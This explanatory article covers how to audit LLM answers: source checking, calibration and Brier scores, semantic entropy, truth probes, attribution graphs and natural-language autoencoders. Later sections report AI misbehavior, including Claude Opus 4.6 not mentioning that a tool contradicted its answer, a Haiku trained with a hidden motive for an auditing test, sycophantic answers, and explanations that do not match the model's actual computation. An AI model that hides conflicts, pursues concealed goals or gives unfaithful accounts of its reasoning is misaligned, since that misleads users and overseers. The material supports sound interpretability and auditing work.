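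An auditor with a complete log can settle most of these cases without knowing why the model made the claim. If the answer reports a test run and the log contains no call that could have run it, the report is false. A user who sees only the final answer can't make this comparison, so applications have good reason to display tool calls, as the Model Context Protocol recommends.

### The cost of checking

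Search lets a reader check an answer against its sources, but checking takes time. The two annotators in the HalluHard study, both postgraduate students, needed about ten hours to check ten answers because they first had to understand the papers cited. A specialist might have answered the questions in less time without a chatbot.

Search also changes which errors remain. In GPT-5.2's research answers, the share of failed claims with a source that didn't check out fell from 37% without search to 12% with it. A reader could catch many of these errors just by trying to find the source. There were fewer errors overall with search, but a larger share of them could be caught only by reading the source.

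When a model reasons more, it can give the reader more references to check. On the legal questions, without search, Claude Opus 4.5 cited 734 different references at its lowest reasoning setting and 1,073 at its highest, while its hallucination rate hardly changed, at 46.2% and 44.8%. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answers appeared again in later ones, so finding one is a reason to check the rest of the conversation.

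Software can do part of the checking. Fan and colleagues paid about $0.11 for the web searches needed to judge ten answers, not counting the cost of running the judge model. The model's decisions about whether a source supported a claim differed from the annotators' about one time in eight. That is accurate enough to choose which claims a person should check first, but not to approve a medical or legal answer without a person reading the sources.

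How much a search helps a reader check an answer therefore depends on the question. It lets a reader confirm the meaning of PGGB in a minute, when otherwise they could only believe or doubt the model's answer. For a long research answer, the reader still has to find the relevant passage in each source. If the model quotes the passage it relies on, the reader can search the document for those exact words, but must still decide whether the passage supports the claim.

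## Can the model's confidence be trusted?

Checking every source in a long answer can take hours, so a reader would like to start with the claims most likely to be wrong. A measure of confidence could help, but "confidence" can mean the probability of a token, the probability that a claim is true, or the certainty expressed in the answer's wording. The reader wants the probability that a claim is true, and the other two are only evidence for it, sometimes poor evidence.

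### From tokens to claims

Suppose a model has a 96% chance of naming Warsaw as the capital of Poland, split equally among four wordings: "Warsaw", "It's Warsaw", "The capital is Warsaw" and "Warsaw is the capital of Poland". Each wording then has a probability of only 24%. Software that looked up the probability of the answer as written would report 24%, although the model hardly ever names another city. Adding up the four wordings gives 96%, but this measures only how often the model would answer "Warsaw", not how often such answers are right.

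Token probabilities can also be misleadingly high. Once "Polynomial" is in the context, "Gaussian" may be nearly certain because it fits. Reasoning before an answer has a similar effect, because it usually settles the answer before the model writes it out. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to reason and found that the average probability of its answer tokens differed from its accuracy by 36 percentage points.

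### Calibration

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. In the same way, a model is calibrated if 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Imagine a model that has answered 100 questions:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0 points |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
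| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each row. Here it is (20 × 0 + 30 × 10 + 50 × 15) ÷ 100, or 10.5 points. This model is overconfident. Its average confidence is 83.5%, but only 73% of its answers are right.

A model that gets 73% of its answers right and gives every answer a confidence of 73% has no calibration error, but a reader can't tell which answers to check first. Researchers therefore also measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

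The Brier score reflects both calibration and ranking. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. A wrong answer costs 0.90 at 95% confidence and 0.36 at 60%. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model gives it a confidence of q, the average cost is:

p × (1 − p) + (q − p)²

This is lowest when q equals p, so a model can't improve its expected score by exaggerating or by hedging.

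### Before and after post-training

In a multiple-choice question, a single token such as "B" can be the whole answer, so the answer's probability isn't split among different wordings. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) used such questions, from part of the knowledge test MMLU, to find that GPT-4 was less calibrated after post-training. OpenAI grouped the answer options by the probability GPT-4 gave them and plotted the share in each group that were right.

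GPT-4 is now an old model, but others show the same pattern. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B was well calibrated on MMLU before post-training, but that several post-trained versions were significantly overconfident.

Pretraining favors calibration because correcting a miscalibrated probability lowers the loss. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) extends this argument from tokens to meanings. To make every wording of "Paris" less likely, the network has to adjust its probabilities from the first token. It can do so only if it can already estimate which answer it will give.

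They tested this by sampling 50 answers to each question, grouping those with the same meaning, and using the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. In more than 650 tests on trivia and mathematics, nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including some with fewer than a billion parameters. Post-trained models were often overconfident. Among three versions of Mistral 7B, the base model and the one with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the one that also had preference training with DPO. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, DPO uses a different kind of loss from pretraining.

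Written reasoning also worsened calibration in mathematics, as the theory predicts, because a model usually can't estimate its final answer before working through the problem. Base models became underconfident when they reasoned. On easier problems, their most common answer was almost always right, even when many samples gave a different one.

### Estimates of the model's own knowledge

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) studies whether models can assess their own knowledge. One method, P(True), samples several answers from the model, shows them to it, then picks one and asks whether it is "(a) True" or "(b) False". The probability of the token "a" is the confidence score. The other method, P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", trains the model to predict from a question whether it would answer correctly.

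*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the results as showing that larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Training a model to predict P(IK) requires questions with known answers, and the trained model may do badly on other kinds of questions. Both methods also need access to either the probability of a particular token or the model's parameters, which users of closed models may lack.

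### Semantic entropy

Another approach is to see how much a model's answers differ in meaning when it answers the same question repeatedly. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published such a method in *Nature*. It has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, with enough randomness that they can differ. Farquhar and colleagues used ten.
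2. Group the answers by meaning. A second language model compares pairs of answers, and two belong together if each implies the other. In reply to "What is the capital of France?", "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as the same answer.
3. Measure the spread across the groups with this formula:

semantic entropy = −(the sum of P × ln P over all groups)

P is the probability of a group. The full method calculates it from the token probabilities of the sampled answers, while a simpler version uses the share of those answers that fall in the group.

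Suppose a chatbot answers the question about PGGB ten times. Five answers give "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" in various wordings, three give "Perfect Guard Group Buy" and two give the correct "PanGenome Graph Builder". The shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the three terms in the sum are:

0.5 × ln 0.5 = −0.35
0.3 × ln 0.3 = −0.36
0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.32

The semantic entropy is therefore 1.03. It would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning, 0.33 if they split nine to one, and 2.30 if all ten meanings were different. Without the grouping step, ten different wordings of one answer would also score 2.30. The score suggests that the chatbot's answers to this question are unreliable. It doesn't show which of the three is right, and choosing the most common one would be a mistake here.

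Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on five sets of questions and six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy without grouping and 0.687 for a simplified form of P(IK). Scores were similar for models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. Counting samples worked about as well as using token probabilities. These models are now old, and P(True) improved with model size, so the methods could rank differently today.

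Longer answers take more work because they contain many claims. The researchers extracted 150 claims about 21 people from biographies written by GPT-4, generated questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. They scored each claim by the average entropy across its questions. These scores detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

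The main weakness of semantic entropy is that it is zero whether a model always gives the same false answer or always gives the right one. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim to detect only "confabulations", meaning wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random draw. The method can miss a misconception that the model learned from many web pages. It can also raise false alarms. When Llama 2 dated the launch of a television service sometimes to "1998" and sometimes to "1 October 1998", the grouping step treated these as different meanings, although both were right.

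### Stated confidence

Asking a model for its confidence is the easiest way to get a score, but the reply, such as "90%", is just more tokens, and it tracks accuracy only if training has connected the two. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes evidence that stated confidence partly imitates how people express certainty in the training text. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), post-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether their answers are right or wrong. The spread of their token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones much better than their stated confidence does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model's internal activity can carry a well-calibrated signal of accuracy that is almost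 unrelated to its stated confidence.

Some larger models do well on multiple-choice questions. For a test called ConfidenceBench, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, wrote 200 private questions with four options each and asked 15 models for an answer and a probability. Some questions were about mathematics or physical situations. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for facts that a model could hardly know, such as the color of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Someone who guesses at random and always states 25% would have an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the models did worse than that. These are some of the results:

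| Respondent | Right | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 7 points | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 9 points | 0.103 |
| One human volunteer | 71% | 5 points | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 77% | 7 points | 0.117 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 34 points | 0.367 |

The volunteer had internet access and one minute per question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest Google models in the test, scored worse than the roughly 0.25 it would have got by stating 55% confidence every time. On the questions about unknowable facts, the better models tended to state 25% confidence, even though their guesses were right more often than that.

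The same models can look very different on harder questions. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult questions. Scale AI also uses it to measure calibration, based on the confidence that models state. Its February 2026 figures, reproduced in the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, give calibration errors of 46% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The calculation gives extra weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy, and some of the exam's answers may be wrong. But Claude's accuracy was 34% and Gemini's was 46%, so errors this large probably mean that both models still stated high confidence on many questions they got wrong.

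Better performance doesn't guarantee better calibration. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) includes a task in which models fill gaps in proofs. Gemini 3 had the second-best results but a calibration error of 27 points, while GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 had errors of 12 or 13 points. Claude Opus 4.5 was among the better-calibrated models even though its accuracy was only 41%.

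Newer models also differ from each other. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked six models 41 questions about a set of invented financial documents, three times each. When the folder held only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of at least 90% for all 123 answers. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but only 83% of the answers were right. Because the model stated nearly the same confidence for every answer, a reader could make almost no use of it in choosing which answers to check.

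Claude Fable 5 stated a confidence of 90% or more for 97 of its answers. Its confidence in these answers averaged 94.5%, and 94.8% of them were right. When Sánchez added irrelevant documents to the folder, its confidence in such answers averaged 93.5%, but 88.9% were right. The test is small. Its automatic grader also rejected some correct answers because of their format, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million", so the true gaps between confidence and accuracy may be smaller for GPT-5.6 Sol.

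A model's confidence that it can solve a problem may be even less accurate. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave at least an even chance of proving or disproving. After the researchers removed problems that were unclear or already solved, 87 remained. The model then worked on them for about three weeks:

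| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (5%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (38%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The forecasts add up to about 54 solved conjectures, but the model solved nine. That is still impressive, but a mathematician who relied on the forecasts would have been badly misled. The ranking was still useful, with an AUROC of 0.714. Problems with a forecast of at least 75% were about three times as likely to be solved as the rest. The model chose the problems itself and was more likely to pick ones whose difficulty it had underestimated, so the gap between forecast and actual solutions might be smaller for problems chosen by someone else.

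### Training for calibrated confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a right answer and ignores the confidence that comes with it. Damani and colleagues changed this by subtracting the squared gap between confidence and outcome from the reward:

reward = outcome − (confidence − outcome)²

A right answer at 90% confidence scores 0.99, and a wrong one scores −0.81. A wrong answer at 10% confidence scores −0.01. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% confidence scores 0.36 on average, while stating 95% scores only 0.24.

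The penalty has to be bounded. If it were the cross-entropy loss, which grows without limit, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would get an average reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. A wrong answer stated with 0% confidence would get 0, so the model would do better by deliberately answering wrong. With the squared penalty, a calibrated model gets an average reward of p² for an answer with probability p of being right, so an answer more likely to be right always gets a higher average reward.

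Damani and colleagues tested their method on Qwen2.5-7B with questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so the model often lacked information. They then tested it on six other sets of questions:

| Training | Right, same kind of question | Calibration error | Right, other questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
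| Base model | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| Reward with calibration | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

The new reward almost eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions with little loss of accuracy. On other questions, it cut the error by more than half compared with the ordinary reward, to 21 points, which is still large. The model's confidence also became more informative, with an AUROC of 0.68 on other questions, compared with 0.50, no better than chance, under the ordinary reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by also using the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

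This training addresses a problem with some models, which state the same confidence for every answer and so make their figures useless. But it needs questions with known answers, and the results suggest that calibration carries over only partly to new subjects.

### When token probabilities are hidden

Companies often don't let users see token probabilities, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues note. A user can still ask the model to state its confidence, or ask the same question several times in separate conversations and compare the answers. The simpler version of semantic entropy requires only counting how many answers share each meaning. Ten samples give only a rough estimate. A model that gives something other than its usual answer a fifth of the time would still give the usual answer ten times in a row in about 11% of such tests.

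Another option is to have an open-weight model compute the probability of the closed model's answer. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this measures the open model's uncertainty about the text, which may differ from the closed model's. Asking other companies' models is more informative when they disagree than when they agree, because models tend to fail on the same questions. Sánchez found that failures were correlated among all six models, although the size of the correlation depended heavily on how answers were graded.

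An auditor can test a model's stated confidence by asking it questions with known answers, of the same kind as those being audited. If answers with a stated confidence of 98% are right 83% of the time, 83% is the better estimate for the next one. The test needs many questions, because even if a model's true accuracy is 90%, its score on 100 questions will often land anywhere between 84 and 96 by chance. The correction applies only to that model version and that kind of question, and it assigns the same 83% to every answer with a stated confidence of 98%, including the wrong ones.

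## Can the computation behind an answer be inspected?

A model can state the same 98% confidence in a right answer and a wrong one, but the computations behind the two differ. Anyone who has the parameters and the context can record every number in those computations, but interpreting the numbers is much harder. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, produces a list of 8,192 numbers for each token at each of its 80 layers. A 500-token answer therefore produces more than 300 million numbers, none of which has a label such as "Texas" or "unsure".

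### Features

Neurons, the individual units that transform a token's list after attention, are hard to interpret because a typical neuron responds to many unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a methods paper from Anthropic, gives superposition as one likely reason. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

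Suppose a model has only two numbers to represent three concepts. It could represent Texas as (1, 0), basketball as (−0.5, 0.87) and rabbits as (−0.5, −0.87). Text about Texas produces (1, 0). To test for a concept, we multiply each number in the text's pair by the matching number in the concept's pair and add the results, which gives 1 for Texas and −0.5 for the other two. Text about Texas and basketball produces the sum of their pairs, (0.5, 0.87), which scores about 0.5 for each of them and −1 for rabbits. The first number means little on its own because all three concepts affect it. If the text is about all three, their pairs cancel to (0, 0) and the information is lost, so the arrangement works only when few concepts are active at a time.

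Each of these pairs is a direction in the model's internal activity. A direction that matches a concept is called a feature. Researchers look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, and describes each list of activity as a sum of a few of them:

activity ≈ a₁ × d₁ + a₂ × d₂ + … + a constant list

The strengths a₁, a₂ and so on are nearly all zero. Training minimizes this loss:

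loss = squared error of the description + λ × number of active features

If λ is 0.1, a description with two features and an error of 0.5 has a loss of 0.7, while one with ten features and an error of 0.1 has a loss of 1.1, so the shorter description is preferred. If λ is 0.01, the longer description has the lower loss, 0.20 compared with 0.52. The researchers choose λ, so they partly determine how finely the dictionary divides up the model's activity.

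The dictionary doesn't come with labels either. People or other models read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and guess what these have in common. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a feature in Google's small model Gemma that responds to sentences such as "The cause of the fire remains under investigation", and labeled it "unknown". Labels are often too broad. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active in all of them. They found none, because each "during" feature was active in only some of the contexts.

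### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorized a similar sentence. The answer is the same either way. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a method called an attribution graph to find out which it was:

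1. They replaced the neurons with a transcoder. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda had explored this relative of the sparse autoencoder for the same purpose. It imitates what the neurons do to a token's list, but does so with sparse features. The version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active for an average token.
2. They corrected the replacement for this one prompt. Wherever its results differed from the real model's, they added the difference as an "error node", which has no interpretation. They also copied the attention weights from the real model.
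3. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to every later one and to the logit of the answer.
4. They pruned the graph, dropping features and connections with little effect on the answer. This typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the share of the behavior that the graph explains by about 20%.
5. They grouped related features by hand, and then changed those features in the real model to see whether its output changed as the graph predicted.

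The third step is simple arithmetic, because fixing the attention weights makes the features' contributions add up:

contribution of feature A to feature B = activity of A × weight from A to B

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the "Texas" feature has an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to "say Austin", so it contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2. "Say a capital" contributes 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, and "Dallas" directly contributes 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, for a total of 3.6. If "say Austin" becomes active when the total is above 3, it is active here. Without the contribution from "Texas", the total would be 1.6 and "say Austin" would stay inactive.

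In the real graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "say a capital" to activate "say Austin". There was also a shortcut that skipped the intermediate step. The tests on the real model supported the main path:

| Change to the model's activity | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" weakens, but "Texas" hardly changes |
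| Suppress "say a capital" | The model's answer is no longer a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

For the last test, the researchers took the "California" features from the same question about Oakland. This test is the most convincing of the four, because a model that was only reciting a memorized sentence about Dallas would not give a correct answer about California. An auditor could therefore say what steps led to the answer for this prompt, although a shortcut also contributed.

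### Familiar names and missing facts

Lindsey and colleagues used the same method to study a type of hallucination. When they ran Haiku like a base model and gave it "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball". Batkin is an unknown name, and any sport is a plausible next word. When they ran Haiku as an assistant and asked the same thing, it responded with an apology and a statement that it could find no record of such a sports figure.

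The graph suggests that the assistant declines to answer by default. Features that respond to the format of an assistant conversation activate a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question. A personal name also activates "unknown name" features, which further activate the "can't answer" group. But when the name is Michael Jordan, features for Jordan activate "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball".

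Changing the features' activity had much the effect this account predicts. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, Haiku named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features for Jordan, Haiku sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical". But activating "unknown name" for Jordan didn't make Haiku decline to answer, and most effects required changes much larger than the features' normal activity. The researchers concluded they had found only part of the mechanism.

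The circuit can fail when a name is familiar but the fact is missing. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by other people. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active. Suppressing them strongly enough made Haiku decline, as it did without any intervention when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study. This explains how Haiku can guess instead of declining by default, although its ability to produce a plausible guess comes from pretraining. It would also fit the finding by Fan and colleagues that models tend to decline questions about invented items and guess about obscure real ones.

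Ferrando and colleagues had already found similar features in two Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Some features responded almost only to known items, and others almost only to unknown items, across all four categories. One feature was active for "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, and another for the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and the nonexistent film *20 Angry Men*.

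Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smaller model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could also make it decline to answer about a famous player. Removing the feature's direction from the model's parameters greatly reduced its refusals. The feature also lowers the attention that later layers give to the name, so they extract fewer facts about it, which seems to explain part of the effect. The researchers found these features in the base model, but the features also controlled refusals in the assistant, which suggests that post-training used an existing signal.

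To strengthen a feature, Ferrando and colleagues added a list of numbers about twice as large as the activity already present, which is far outside the range of normal use. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that a faithful explanation must predict the effects of the kinds of intervention that occurred during training. By that standard, these experiments show that the features can control refusals, but they are weaker evidence of how much the features do so in ordinary conversation.

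### Truth probes

An auditor who only wants to know whether an answer is likely to be false may not need a graph. A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's activity h at one token and computes:

P(answer is true) = σ(w · h + b)

Here σ turns the result into a probability, and w and b are learned from answers already marked right or wrong. Once trained, a probe takes almost no compute to run, and unlike semantic entropy, it doesn't need repeated samples.

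The choice of token matters a great deal. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the useful one is at "Hartford". Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, compared several signals on a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. These are their AUROC scores:

| Signal | Trivia | Pronoun references | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True), the model's rating of its own answer | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
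| Lowest logit within the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Probe at the last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The model's activity therefore contains information about errors that is mostly absent from its output probabilities. For some questions, the probe favored the correct answer even though the model usually gave a wrong one.

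But a probe trained on one kind of question often fails on another. Orgad and colleagues found that their probes carried over only between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Between other tasks, they did no better than the logits. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on simple statements were almost perfect on such statements from the fourth layer on. But when the statements contained a "not", the probes from layers 4 to 10 labeled nearly every true one false and nearly every false one true. A probe that had learned only whether words like "Paris" and "France" belong together would make the same mistakes. Probes from the middle layers handled negation well.

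Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues had more success across subjects in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026). Their probes for Llama 3.3 70B scored above 0.95 on the kind of truth they were trained on and carried over well among five kinds, including definitions, logic and facts about fictional worlds. But on sycophantic answers, where the model had dropped its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise, the probes scored about 0.55, barely better than guessing. A probe trained on all the kinds together, including sycophantic answers, did well on every one, so the information was present even though a probe trained only on plain facts had not detected it.

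Post-training appears to make this failure worse. Probes trained on factual, logical and similar statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.62 in the post-trained version.

Other changes can also make a probe fail. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites work by Kumar in which a change of writing style alone made probes on a 27-billion-parameter model perform no better than chance. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier probes on role-play in which characters contradict the facts. It treats training data as the most important difference between the probes, because that data determines which accidental patterns a probe picks up. *Not One Belief* (2026) gives the more basic warning that a probe may learn the task from its examples without showing what the model itself represents. An auditor should therefore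 test a probe on answers of the same kind and style as those under audit.

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes probes trained to flag invented names, dates and references as a model writes a long answer. On Llama 3.3 70B, a simple probe scored 0.87, a version that also made small adjustments to the model scored 0.90, and semantic entropy scored 0.71. Although trained only on such details, the probes also detected wrong answers in mathematics, so the choice of training data may explain some of the failures elsewhere.

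The labels behind these scores are imperfect. Claude 4 Sonnet produced them by searching the web, and a person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. In a test with 904 planted errors, the labeling method caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details.

Obeso and colleagues also found that a probe on one model can detect hallucinations in text written by another. An auditor who can't inspect a closed model could therefore run its answer through an open model and use a probe there to score the answer. The finding also suggests that the probes respond partly to textual features typical of invented details, and to that extent they reveal little about the computation that produced the text.

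### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these capture only a small part of what the model did.

One reason is that the replacement is inexact. The largest transcoder for Haiku has a reconstruction error of 21.7%. For a smaller 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues ran the replacement without corrections and found that its most likely next token matched the original's in only half the cases. They left out tokens that were easy for the model to predict, and including them would have raised the figure. Error nodes make up the numerical difference between the replacement and the original, but they don't show how the original computed it. When a user disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling, almost all the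 nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

The graphs also take the attention weights as given. When asked what year World War II ended, with the options 1776, 1945 and 1865, Haiku correctly chose B. The graph shows that the answer came from the letter next to 1945, but not how the model picked out 1945, which is the step an auditor would care about.

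Even the number of steps between prompt and answer can depend on the tool. Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model an analogy, "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", and built one graph with features that act on all later layers and another with features that act on one layer at a time. The average path from prompt to answer was 2.3 steps in the first graph and 3.7 in the second. The second graph included a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, which the first graph merged into its earliest layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it may leave out steps that the model takes.

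Tests on the original model moderately support the graphs. A feature's calculated influence on another feature had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first. Predictions of a change's effects were reasonably good one layer later but much worse over many layers.

A trained researcher needs one to two hours to understand a graph, plus time for the tests, and each graph covers a single token. A 500-token answer would take at least 500 hours, although an auditor could skip predictable tokens and concentrate on a few names and numbers. Long contexts are another problem. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses attribution graphs to judge whether code is correct, worked with a 2-billion-parameter model and skipped every prompt longer than 550 characters.

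For the same reasons, finding no problem is weak evidence that there is none. Lindsey and colleagues warn that a safety audit using their method would very likely miss the important computation, so an audit that finds no problem should only slightly lower the estimated risk.

### Recent progress

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates some of the work of interpreting a model's computation. It groups features by what activates them and what they affect, and has a language model describe each group and score the descriptions. The system recovered understandable circuits on tasks people had already analyzed by hand. In Llama 3.1 8B, it also found groups of features responsible for a trick that gets the model to give harmful advice.

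Another approach uses a graph's shape instead of its labels. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) reports that when a model answers from retrieved documents, correct answers tend to have deeper and better-connected graphs than answers that don't follow the documents. It uses this difference to train an error detector. Like a probe, the detector can flag a suspicious answer without showing which step went wrong.

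*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for translating a model's internal activity, recorded as a list of numbers, into sentences. One copy of the model learns to describe the list in words, and a second copy learns to rebuild the list from the description alone. Training rewards a close match between the rebuilt list and the original. The rebuilt lists score 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 0 means guessing the average list every time and 1 means a perfect copy.

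The method works on large commercial models, and Anthropic used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one test, the researchers gave Opus a calculation with the answer 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. A log of the tool call would show the mismatch but not its cause. The descriptions suggested that Opus had already computed 491 while reading the question, and an attribution graph supported this. A feature for "ends in 91" from the earlier computation outweighed one for "ends in 92" from the tool's result.

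The descriptions also helped explain why an early version of Opus sometimes replied in Russian to English messages. Well before the reply began, the descriptions mentioned Russian, as if the user's English were a translation. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

The descriptions contain hallucinations. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that doesn't appear in the passage. A reader can easily catch such errors by comparing the description with the text, but a false claim about the model's internal activity would be much harder to detect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes are more reliable than details, and that claims repeated over several tokens are more often true. They treat the descriptions as hypotheses to test with other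 methods.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a harder test. Researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a hidden motive, and an automated auditor had to identify the motive without seeing the training data. With the descriptions, the auditor succeeded 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% with other tools, but it still usually failed. The method also generates hundreds of tokens for each list it describes, so running it on every token of a long conversation would take too much computation.

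All of these methods require access to a model's parameters, or at least its internal activity. Outsiders can get both for open-weight models. *circuit-tracer*, an openly available program, builds attribution graphs and runs interventions on any model that has a ready-made transcoder. Neuronpedia, a website for this kind of research, hosts replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations. Only the company behind a closed model such as Claude or ChatGPT can examine it this way or give an outside auditor the access to do so.

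## Does a model's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

Someone who can't inspect a model's computation can still ask the model how it reached an answer, but its explanation may not match what it did. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One makes a rough estimate, near 92. The other works out the last digit exactly, since numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together these give 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method children learn in school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

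That method gives 95, so a reader who checked the explanation would find no error, but the model used a different method to get the answer. Anthropic suggests that the mismatch comes from training. A model learns to explain arithmetic by predicting explanations that people wrote, and people write about carrying the 1. It learns to add because correct sums also help it predict text, and it can add by any internal method that works. The training loss doesn't reward the model for making its explanation match its computation.

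### Reasoning before the answer

Claude gave this explanation after its answer, too late to affect the sum. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can affect it, because the model can build on what it has already written. For example, once it has written "6 + 9 = 15", it can use the 15 in the next step. But the model produces its reasoning token by token, like the answer, and nothing in that process checks whether the text is a complete or true account of the computation.

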